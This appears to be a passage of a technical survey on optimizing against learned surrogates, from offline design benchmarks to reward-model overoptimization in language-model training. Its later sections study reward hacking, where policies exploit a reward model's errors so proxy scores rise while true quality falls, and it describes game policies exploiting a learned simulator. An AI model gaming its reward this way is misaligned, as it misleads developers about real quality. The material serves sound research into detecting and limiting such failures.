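Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, start from the fact that gradient ascent follows slopes. They compare m steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate with m steps on the true function, from the same starting point and with the same step size λ. They assume that the true function changes at a rate of at most ℓ and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most μ. The difference in true value between the two end points is then at most

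mλℓ(1 + λμ)^(m−1) × (largest gradient error)

The largest error is over all possible inputs, so this condition is stricter than requiring accuracy only along the search path. If λ is at most 1/m, the factor multiplying the gradient error stays below ℓe^μ however many steps the search takes. With ℓ = 1, μ = 1 and a gradient error of 0.001, the two searches end within about 0.003 of each other in true value. Raising μ to 10 raises the bound to about 22, even though neither search could change the true value by more than about 1. The bound is therefore useful only for gently curving functions.

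The bound is also relative to gradient ascent on the true function, which may itself stop far from the optimum. Hoang and colleagues point out that a search that barely moves makes the bound almost zero but gains almost nothing.

Nobody observes the true gradient, even at the data points. Hoang and colleagues therefore take pairs of data points, add up the surrogate's slopes along the line between them, and train the surrogate so that the total matches the difference in measured value. If the sum is exact, the total equals the difference between the surrogate's predictions at the two points. The data still test the surrogate only at the recorded points, and the slopes in between depend on the form of the model.

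In one test on inputs drawn from a different distribution, this training gave more accurate gradients than ordinary regression. But those inputs were clustered more tightly than the training data around the same centre, so the test provides little evidence about extrapolation.

### When the optimum lies outside the data

In the sine example, the surrogate has exactly the right values, ranking and slopes between −π and π, where there are data. No check on that range could be used to predict where the search would start to fail outside it.

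The same is true of any criterion computed from a dataset. If two possible true functions agree on every recorded case, they give the same ranking loss, the same matched slopes and the same artificial paths. A method will then return the same design for both, even if their best designs differ. A better criterion can make better use of the data, but it can't supply missing information.

New information would probably be most useful along the path the algorithm takes, where predictions need to be accurate. In the website example, a few trials of the pairs that the greedy algorithm has to compare would identify the good group, while thousands more campaigns like the old ones would not.

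Richer records can also help. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) assumes that each sample lists which items a selection covered, instead of only how many. From such records, the advertiser could see that different websites in a group kept reaching the same people. With this information, an algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best coverage for some sources of data, but not all.

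Knowledge of the function's structure can also justify extrapolation. Suppose each website has its own readers, so audiences add up, and past campaigns included each website independently at random. The average audience of campaigns that included a website, minus the average of those that didn't, estimates that website's readership. The advertiser can then buy ads on the 100 websites with the highest estimates, even if no past campaign combined them. Balkanski and colleagues proved that this method comes arbitrarily close to the best selection as n grows.

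The method also works when elements overlap somewhat. If every element always adds at least a fraction 1 − c of what it would contribute alone, it guarantees about (1 − c)² of the best value, or 81% when c is 0.1. In the example with ten groups, a second website from a shared group adds nobody, so c is 1 and the guarantee is zero.

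## Designing materials, proteins and robots from fixed datasets, 2018 onward

Engineers were optimizing surrogates of wings and engines long before deep learning, but they usually kept running the real simulator too. In *A Framework for Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions*, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that evolutionary search scored only by a surrogate could converge on a false optimum, a peak of the surrogate that isn't a peak of the true function. They recommended running the true simulation on some designs in every generation, or on every design in some generations, and refitting the surrogate to the results.

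A trust region is a more systematic way to check the surrogate. The engineer lets the search move at most a distance r from the current design, runs the true simulation on the proposed design, and divides the actual improvement by the predicted one. The engineer can increase r if the ratio is near 1, reduces r if the ratio is small, and discards the new design if it is worse than the current one. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998) developed this approach for engineering surrogates in *A Trust-Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models in Optimization*. The usual convergence proofs require the surrogate to match the true value and slope at each current design.

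In the sine example, unrestricted maximization followed a straight line to −2π, where the true effect was 0. Suppose a trust-region search starts at −π with r = 1. The line predicts a gain of 1 at −4.14, and the true gain is 0.84, so r doubles. The engineer redraws the line using the curve's value and slope at −4.14. The new line predicts a further gain of 1.08 at −6.14, but the true value there is 0.70 lower than at −4.14. After this second check, the engineer rejects the move and halves r, which stops the search from following the line too far.

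A laboratory that has old measurements but no budget for new ones can't make these checks. Offline optimization deals with this situation.

### Exploiting a learned game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They then ran a long search for a policy, a rule for choosing moves, entirely inside the imitation. Some of the policies they found moved in ways that kept the imitated monsters from firing at all, but the monsters in the real game fired as usual.

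A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the imitation of the game adds to what happens next. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each policy in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
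| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Moving at random scored 210 in the real game, so the two policies with nearly perfect simulated scores were no better than chance. Randomness in the learned game helps because a trick that depends on the imitation responding in one exact way stops working reliably. Too much randomness makes the learned game so unpredictable that the search learns less. The simulated scores fall at every step down the table, so selecting a temperature by those scores would have led to 0.10, while tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was best.

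### Staying near the data

Without true evaluations, any protection has to come from the dataset and from assumptions about the problem. Kim and colleagues organize offline methods around Bayes' rule:

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)

The left side is the distribution of designs with score y, and someone who wants a high score would like to sample from it with y set high. On the right, p(y | x) is a surrogate that gives the probability of each score for a design x, and p(x) is how common that design is among realistic ones. Plain gradient ascent uses only the surrogate, so it can choose a design for which p(x) is practically zero.

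Brookes, Park and Listgarten introduced conditioning by adaptive sampling (CbAS) in 2019. It uses both factors:

1. Fit a surrogate to the data, and train a generative model p₀ to produce designs like those in the data.
2. Draw designs from the current generator p_t, which starts out as p₀. Weight each design by [p₀(x)/p_t(x)] × P(score ≥ s), where s is a threshold and the surrogate supplies the probability.
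3. Retrain the generator on the weighted designs and repeat, raising s as the designs improve.

The ratio p₀(x)/p_t(x) corrects for the generator's drift, so the target for a given threshold is always p₀(x) × P(score ≥ s). Without the ratio, each round would build on the designs of the last, and the generator could move steadily away from the data. Suppose p₀ produces design A once in a thousand draws and design B once in a million, and the surrogate gives A a 10% chance of passing the threshold and B a 90% chance. The final generator should still produce A about 111 times as often as B.

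CbAS keeps its surrogate fixed, although the generator moves to regions where the surrogate may be less accurate. Fannjiang and Listgarten's autofocusing (2020) refits the surrogate in each round, weighting each data point by p_t(x)/p₀(x) so that the fit emphasizes the region the generator has reached. This helps only while the dataset has points in that region. If a few points have most of the weight, the refitted surrogate depends heavily on them.

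Both methods also need a good model of what realistic designs look like, which can be harder to learn than the score. When the task was to choose the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot, CbAS scored 0.141 on a scale where the best design in its data scored 1.

### Learning the inverse map

Kumar and Levine's model inversion networks (2019) learn p(x | y) directly. The network takes a desired score y and a random vector z, and outputs a design. A second network is trained to distinguish these outputs from real designs with the same score, while the first is trained to produce designs that the second can't distinguish from real ones. After training, the designer picks a high y, draws many values of z and collects the designs.

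An ordinary inverse network averages different solutions, and adding the random vector z avoids this. For a target of 0.6 in the sine example, the network can output 0.64 for some values of z and 2.50 for others, instead of a value in between.

Choosing the target score y is harder, because a score that is common in the data produces designs like the recorded ones, while a score far above the data requires the network to extrapolate. Kumar and Levine's method searches for a y that is high but still supported by the data. The network outputs a design even for an impossible score, and it doesn't predict the design's effect, so nothing in the output shows that the design falls short.

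### Conservative objective models

Conservative objective models keep gradient ascent and change the surrogate. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a network to fit the data while predicting low scores for the designs that a search would find. The loss is

½ × (average of (f̂(x) − y)² over the data) + α × (average of f̂ over μ − average of f̂ over the data)

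Here μ is the set of designs reached by taking 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current f̂ from recorded designs. Training alternates between finding these designs and adjusting the network. The first term is ordinary regression. The second lowers predictions for designs in μ and raises them for recorded designs, and raising them stops the network from lowering every prediction.

Adversarial training also searches for the model's errors during training, but the developer knows the correct label for each altered picture. Nobody knows the true score of a design in μ, so the loss lowers the model's prediction for that design whether or not the prediction was too high.

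The penalty weight α sets how strong this effect is. Suppose the network could choose its prediction for each design separately, with μ held fixed. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

f̂(x) = y − α × [μ(x)/p(x) − 1]

where μ(x) is the design's share of the search results and p(x) is its share of the data. If α is 0.5, a design twice as common in the search results as in the data has its prediction lowered by 0.5, and a recorded design that the search never reaches has its prediction raised by 0.5. Where there are no data, p(x) is zero and the formula sets no lower limit. A real network can't choose predictions separately, so the nearby data hold the prediction up.

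When α is near zero, the surrogate is an ordinary one that the search can exploit, while a very large α makes everything outside the data look worse than everything inside, so the search stays where it started. Tuning α by trial and error would require evaluating designs on the true objective. Trabucco and colleagues instead set a limit τ on how far the average prediction over μ may exceed the average over the data, and the training procedure adjusts α to stay within that limit. After rescaling the scores to a standard deviation of 1, they used τ = 0.5 for every continuous task and τ = 2 for every discrete one.

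They prove that if α is large enough, the average prediction over μ is no higher than the average true value, assuming, among other things, that the true function changes at a limited rate. Because the result is about an average, the surrogate can still overestimate a particular design. The result also covers only designs that the training search can reach, so the final search starts from the best recorded design and takes 50 steps, as the training search does.

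As gradient ascent continued on an ordinary surrogate, the true score of the designs rose at first and then fell. Ascent keeps raising the predicted score, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. With the conservative surrogate, the true score stayed high for much longer.

### Design-Bench

Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, compared these methods on eight tasks with a common scoring rule.

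| Task | What the method designs | Source of the "true" score |
|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence of 8 letters | Laboratory measurements of every sequence |
| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence of 10 letters | Laboratory measurements of every sequence |
| ChEMBL | Small molecule | Random forest fitted to measurements |
| Superconductor | Chemical formula, as 86 numbers | Random forest fitted to measurements |
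| NAS | Layers of an image classifier | Training and testing the classifier |
| Ant Morphology | Body of a four-legged robot, as 60 numbers | Physics simulation |
| D'Kitty Morphology | Body of another four-legged robot, as 56 numbers | Physics simulation |
| Hopper Controller | 5,126 weights of a robot's controller | Physics simulation |

For most tasks, the benchmark withholds the best designs from the method. The method then proposes 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one, averaged over eight runs. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches the worst design in the full dataset, including the withheld designs, and 1 matches the best.

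A method can find a design better than any in its dataset by combining good parts of different designs, if each part contributes to performance independently of the others. Trabucco and colleagues show that plain gradient ascent does this for the function −x² − y². It is harder with real designs, whose parts can interact. On the D'Kitty task, for example, slightly changing the angle of one leg can ruin an otherwise good robot.

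The next table gives results for two tasks. The median is the score of a typical proposal among the 128. CMA-ES is an evolutionary search on an ordinary surrogate.

| Method | Ant, best of 128 | Ant, median | Superconductor, best of 128 | Superconductor, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the data | 0.565 | – | 0.400 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.293 | 0.134 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
| CMA-ES | 1.214 | −0.045 | 0.465 | 0.379 |
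| CbAS | 0.876 | 0.384 | 0.503 | 0.111 |
| Conservative model | 0.944 | 0.519 | 0.439 | 0.386 |

On Ant, gradient ascent took 200 steps from each of the 128 best recorded designs. It would have scored 0.565 without taking any steps. Optimizing the surrogate typically left all 128 designs worse than the best starting point. Averaging five surrogates raised the score only to 0.445, and using the lowest of their five predictions raised it to 0.479. The conservative model reached 0.944.

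On Superconductor the order is reversed, with plain ascent scoring 0.518 and the conservative model 0.439. This may be partly because the true score comes from a random forest, which predicts by averaging recorded temperatures. Its predictions stop changing once a variable is far enough outside the data, so a search that overshoots lowers the score only a little, whereas overshooting on a simulated robot produces legs that don't work.

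Gradient ascent was competitive with the more complex methods on four of the eight tasks. This depended on rescaling every continuous design variable and every score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without rescaling, its result on Hopper was 1.4 times worse. Gradient ascent uses a single step size for all the variables, so if they are on different scales, a step that is small for one may take another far outside its recorded range. Trabucco and colleagues also scaled the step size with the number of variables. Some of the poor results that earlier papers reported for plain ascent may have come from poor scaling.

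The learned inverse scores 0.000 on ChEMBL, the lowest of the ten methods compared. That figure is doubtful, because the learned inverse ranks above gradient ascent on this task in the same paper's table of raw scores. Its scores and standard deviations on Ant, D'Kitty and Superconductor are also identical to those listed for the average of five surrogates, which looks like a copying error. In a later comparison, model inversion networks score 0.894 on Ant.

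In the 2021 paper on conservative models, Trabucco and colleagues reported an average score of 0.985 over seven tasks, compared with 0.699 for CbAS. Most of that gap comes from Hopper, where the conservative model scored 2.056. Without Hopper, the averages are 0.81 and 0.79.

### Best of 128 candidates

Scoring a method by the best of its 128 candidates hides most of its failures. If each candidate independently has only a 3% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 98%. In an extreme case, CMA-ES's best Ant design scored 1.214 on average, better than anything in the full dataset, but its typical design scored below the worst design in that dataset.

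The rule suits a laboratory that can make and test 128 candidates, but those tests are true evaluations. Someone who can build only one robot doesn't know which of the 128 is best, so the median is a better guide. The conservative model's median on Ant was 0.519, slightly below the 0.565 of the best recorded design. On Hopper, its best candidate scored 2.056, but its median candidate scored 0.375, well below a design already in the data that scored 1.

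TF Bind 8's true scores are measurements, which makes it strong evidence in one respect. Gradient ascent reached a score of 0.977, starting from data whose best sequence scored 0.439. But the full list has only about 65,000 sequences, and 128 random picks would include, on average, about one from the top 1%.

### When the "true" objective is a surrogate

For ChEMBL and Superconductor, the final scores also come from a fitted model. Trabucco and colleagues fitted each model to the full dataset, including the designs hidden from the methods being tested, so it was fitted to more data than those methods could use. On measurements held out from training, the Superconductor model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.92 with the true ranking, and the ChEMBL model's ranking had a correlation of 0.71.

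Those figures describe ordinary designs, but the judge has to score designs that a search selected. If both models overrate the same unusual formula, the search will find it and the judge will give it a high score. Errors can also lower a good design's score. A random forest can't predict a temperature higher than the highest in its training data, so it would underrate a superconductor that broke the record.

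This problem is common. Kim and colleagues list 20 benchmark tasks in biology, chemistry and materials science, and in 12 of them the true score comes from a fitted model. They consider evaluations of this kind less convincing. Only the two DNA tasks use a complete table of measurements.

A fitted judge may also score different methods almost identically. Trabucco and colleagues tried a fluorescent protein design task in which the judge was a neural network. Eight of the ten methods, including plain gradient ascent, scored 0.864 or 0.865. The researchers left the task out of the benchmark, although the 2021 paper on conservative models had included it.

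### Methods from 2025 and 2026

In *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared 24 methods on five Design-Bench tasks and a sixth task about mixing training data for language models. Their own method, SPADE, had the best average rank.

SPADE's surrogate predicts a range of possible scores for each design instead of a single score. Training adds one penalty if the average prediction is much higher than the scores of the design's ten nearest neighbours in the data, and another if the predicted range is too narrow. The required width grows with the distance to those neighbours. An evolutionary search then maximizes the average prediction minus its standard deviation, so a more uncertain design needs a higher average to be chosen. Training computes both penalties on recorded designs, so their effect on designs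 further from the data depends on how the network generalizes.

Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *ROOT*, train a generative model to turn poor designs into good ones. Because the dataset has few good designs, they fit many Gaussian processes to it, each with different settings. A Gaussian process is a smooth surrogate that predicts a design's value from its similarity to recorded designs. Gradient descent and ascent on each surrogate produce pairs of poor and good designs, and the model learns to move from the first to the second in small random steps. They then apply it to the best recorded designs to look for better ones. The method assumes that the true function resembles the surrogates, but the dataset provides no way to check this away from the recorded designs.

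| Method | Ant, best of 128 | Ant, median | Superconductor, best of 128 | Average rank of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 0.978 | 0.935 | 0.546 | 2.8 |
| ROOT | 0.965 | 0.712 | 0.525 | 5.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.293 | 0.206 | 0.505 | 14.0 |
| Conservative model | 0.878 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15.3 |
| Gradient ascent on a Gaussian process | 0.948 | 0.569 | 0.499 | 16.0 |

The most important change is in the medians. SPADE's median score on Ant is 0.935, far above the best recorded design, so someone who could build only one robot would probably gain from using SPADE. The conservative model's median is 0.564, almost exactly the score of the best recorded design.

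Gradient ascent scored 0.948 on Ant with a Gaussian process as the surrogate and 0.293 with an ordinary neural network. The search method was the same in both cases, so the lower score came from the surrogate. Far from the data, a standard Gaussian process returns to a constant default value, which prevents its predictions from rising indefinitely as the search moves away. This may explain much of the difference, although the same method was among the weakest on both DNA tasks.

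The conservative model scored higher than plain ascent on four of the six tasks but ranks below it on average, because plain ascent came third on the data-mixing task. Scores also vary between papers. The conservative model scored 0.944 on Ant in the 2022 benchmark and 0.878 here, a larger gap than the one between SPADE and ROOT.

Surrogates trained to rank designs had an average rank of 6.2 (lower is better), and those trained to match slopes had an average rank of 9.2. Ordinary regression followed by the same kind of search had an average rank of 14.0. These results support the theoretical arguments for both training goals.

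Yang and colleagues also removed SPADE's additions one at a time. Without the distance penalties or the extra training on averages and order, SPADE still scored 0.932 on Ant and 0.870 on TF Bind 10, compared with 0.978 and 0.915 for the full method. Most of its advantage over plain ascent on Ant therefore comes from the basic surrogate and the cautious search. Yang and colleagues tuned the strength of the additions separately for each task, while the conservative models used only two settings overall.

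The data-mixing task, which has no hidden designs, is to find the proportions of five text sources that would train the best language model, given 472 recorded mixtures. Only two of the 24 methods scored above 1, SPADE at 1.019 and another at 1.004, and both scores are within one standard error of 1. No method did clearly better than choosing the best recorded mixture.

Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, made the problem harder by giving each method the scores of only the worst 1% of designs. Their method, OptBias, also learns from synthetic functions drawn from Gaussian processes. It first trains a surrogate to match the slopes of many such functions along paths from low to high scores, then adjusts it to the real data. On Ant, the best design with a known score had 0.123. OptBias reached 0.960,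 the conservative model 0.908 and plain ascent 0.734.

The methods had more to work with than 1% of the dataset, because each search started from designs in the rest of it, which the surrogate chose without seeing their scores. On TF Bind 8, the conservative model scored 0.438 in every run, almost exactly the best score in the full training set, so it probably never improved on its starting sequences. OptBias reached 0.945 on the same task.

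### Designs tested in the laboratory

Some designs from fitted surrogates have worked in real experiments. In *Deep diversification of an AAV capsid protein by machine learning*, Bryant, Bashir and colleagues (2021) redesigned part of the shell of a virus used in therapy to carry genes into cells. They trained models on laboratory measurements of which altered shells still assembled, used the models to design new ones, and made and tested 201,426 variants. Of these, 110,689 (55%) were viable, many with more than a dozen changes in a stretch of 28 amino acids. That many random changes would nearly always destroy a protein's function.

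In *Optimal trade-off control in machine learning–based library design*, Zhu, Brookes and colleagues (2024) designed a library of short insertions for the same kind of virus. Their method maximizes the average predicted score plus a bonus for variety, which keeps the library from concentrating on a few sequences whose scores might be wrong. The library was five times as good at packaging genes as the standard one, with almost no loss of variety. It also produced about ten times as many successful variants as the standard library when they selected for infection of human brain tissue.

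Both projects used the surrogate to raise the success rate of a large batch of designs and then tested the batch. A surrogate that is wrong about 45% of its designs is very useful to a laboratory that can test 200,000 at once, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a single design and using it untested.

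## Optimizing against reward models, 2022 onward

A laboratory can test a large batch of designs and keep the ones that work, but training a language model produces far more responses than people could rate, so developers use a reward model to score them. If developers optimize for high scores long enough, the scores can keep rising while the responses stop improving and then get worse. Researchers call this reward overoptimization.

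### Two ways to search

In best-of-N selection, a fixed policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes a few responses to each prompt, and a training step makes those that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. The next step starts from the updated policy, so thousands of small steps can move it far from the original.

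KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved. For a response written by the optimized policy, divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the original one and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this number over the optimized policy's responses, in units called nats. For best-of-N, it follows directly from n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.2 nats for 2 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. After that, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

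KL is a good measure of how much a single method has optimized, but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N, both in improving responses and in overoptimizing against the reward model. One reason may be that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward or the quality of the responses.

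### Overoptimization curves

Measuring overoptimization takes a very large number of true ratings. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this gold model and used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models, or proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

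With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-N formula gives this curve:

| d | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

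The gain peaks at d = 5 and falls to zero at d = 10. These constants only illustrate the shape, since best-of-N would need about 200 billion responses per prompt to reach d = 5. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice for best-of-N.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several on their data, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence. The best-of-N formula has stronger support because they chose it using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model,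 although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization because its responses started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller policy's.

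The optimizer's curse can't explain the fall in gold reward by itself. If the proxy's errors are independent of the gold reward and both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward is lower than a high proxy score suggests, but it still rises with the score. For the gold reward to fall, the errors must behave differently at high scores. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might give them higher scores even when they are far too long.

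In these experiments, the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original policy made training settle at a smaller KL but did not improve the gold reward at any given KL. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the original policy is at most

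σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof sets two separate limits on the gain, and the smaller one applies.

The first limit comes from the KL budget. The original policy chooses without information about the rewards, so its average gain is zero. A standard inequality limits how far an average can move when the distribution moves by K nats. For a normally distributed reward, the limit is K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

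The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about responses outside the data, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. No policy can do better than to pick the best response in the data, and the highest of m normal values is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing a response outside the data.

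For example, let σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With 600 comparisons, the data contain about 12 relevant responses, and the gain is at most 2.3. With 300,000 comparisons, they contain about 6,000, and the limit is 4.2. Five hundred times as much data less than doubles the limit. In the second case, the amount of data sets the maximum gain once K reaches 8.7 nats, and searching harder can't raise it.

The bound levels off, whereas the curves in the 2022 experiments fall. Aouad and colleagues also show that a proxy can get close to the bound by scoring each response with its average gold reward given the comparisons. Allowing more KL with this proxy never lowers the expected gold reward, for the same reason that choosing by posterior mean removes the optimizer's curse. In this model, a shortage of data alone would make the curve flat, and a falling gold reward means that the proxy's scores differ from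 those averages.

Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log(pM). For best-of-N, doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies doubling n. The rule gives only a rate of growth, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. Their construction gets close to the bound by comparing every pair among only about √(2M) responses. This halves the logarithm for large M, so the best achievable gain is known only to within a factor of about 1.4.

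They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, they tried best-of-N with up to 8,192 responses on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward. They also tried tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a probability that rises exponentially with its proxy score. Tilting approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally reach.

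They then fitted the peak gains with a constant plus a multiple of each of four functions of M. The table gives R² for some of the fits. In the noisy datasets, random variation in the ratings changed about a third of the labels.

| Proxy size | Labels | Search | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
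| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. This is because √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, rising only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The two forms fit about equally well for the smallest proxy. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for both larger proxies.

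Aouad and colleagues enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also didn't train any policies, and the gold rewards came from a model, so it is still unknown whether the law holds for reinforcement learning or for human ratings.

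### When a KL limit fails

The σ√(2K) limit depends on the rewards being normally distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how badly a KL limit can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. They model the proxy score as the true value plus an error. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows.

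Suppose the original policy's responses have an error larger than t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. A new policy could behave almost like the original but produce responses with errors above t slightly more often. The next table shows the effect of raising that probability from 1/t³ to 1/t^0.8. The last column shows the most the average error could rise for the same KL if the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1.

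| t | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL (nats) | Largest rise with normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 0.4% | 6 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10²⁷ | 0.000006% | 95 | 0.000003 | 0.002 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so no positive KL limit rules them out. If the true value has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, so nearly all of the gain in score is error.

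The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't establish that training will find them. A search that only samples responses would almost certainly never find a response with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and a policy might well move far from the original instead.

They also examined whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked close to normal, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring sequences found little to exploit. A policy that produced the best sequence found 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the original and gain less than 0.03 in average score. These tests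 measured the score rather than its error, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption, and they give an example in which a weaker one, that the error averages zero at every true value, isn't enough. In the example, the true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for responses with true values between −1 and 1, and zero for all others.

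Keeping only responses that score above 1 gives an average true value of about 0.74. The average falls to 0.57 with a threshold of 2 and 0.34 with a threshold of 3, because most of the responses that pass are mediocre ones with a large error. As the threshold rises further, the average tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because a mediocre response near the top of its range needs a slightly smaller error to pass. With either limit, searching harder gains very little.

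This example produces a rise and fall without heavy tails, so it may explain the 2022 curves. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors in those experiments probably depended on the true value. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the heavy-tailed failure but not this one, and it can also distort the goal. For example, a trading program with a limited reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both earned the minimum reward.

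### Ensembles and pessimism

A KL penalty treats all departures from the original policy alike, whether or not the reward model is accurate there. Developers use ensembles to try to identify which scores are unreliable. They train several reward models and average their scores, or lower the score of any response on which the models disagree.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can help. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

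σ²[1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J]

If the errors of J models were independent, averaging the models would divide the error variance by J. In one test, averaging four models reduced the variance only as much as 1.5 independent ones would have, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones.

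Disagreement between the models reveals only the errors they don't share. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, their scores still agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because one could add any quantity to the true quality of each response and subtract it from every model's error without changing any score. Finding a shared error requires outside information, such as human ratings or a program that checks answers.

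Five models scored answers to mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers per problem from a small language model. Choosing the answer with the highest average score was correct on 10% of the test problems. The best single model was correct on 7.5%, and perfect selection would have been correct on about 37%. Compared with a typical single model, averaging raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points and clearly reduced how much the scores overstated quality. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average. The language model solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so these results may not apply to stronger language models.

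Pessimism lowers a score in proportion to the uncertainty about it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule by imagining an opponent who may replace the estimated distribution of rewards with a worse one, at a price that rises with the KL divergence between the two. If the distribution is normal with mean m and variance s², the resulting score is

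m − s²/(2w)

where w sets the price. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same w as for the KL penalty in training. When w is very large, the rule becomes the plain average. When w is close to zero, the exact version of the rule, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, becomes the lowest score in the ensemble.

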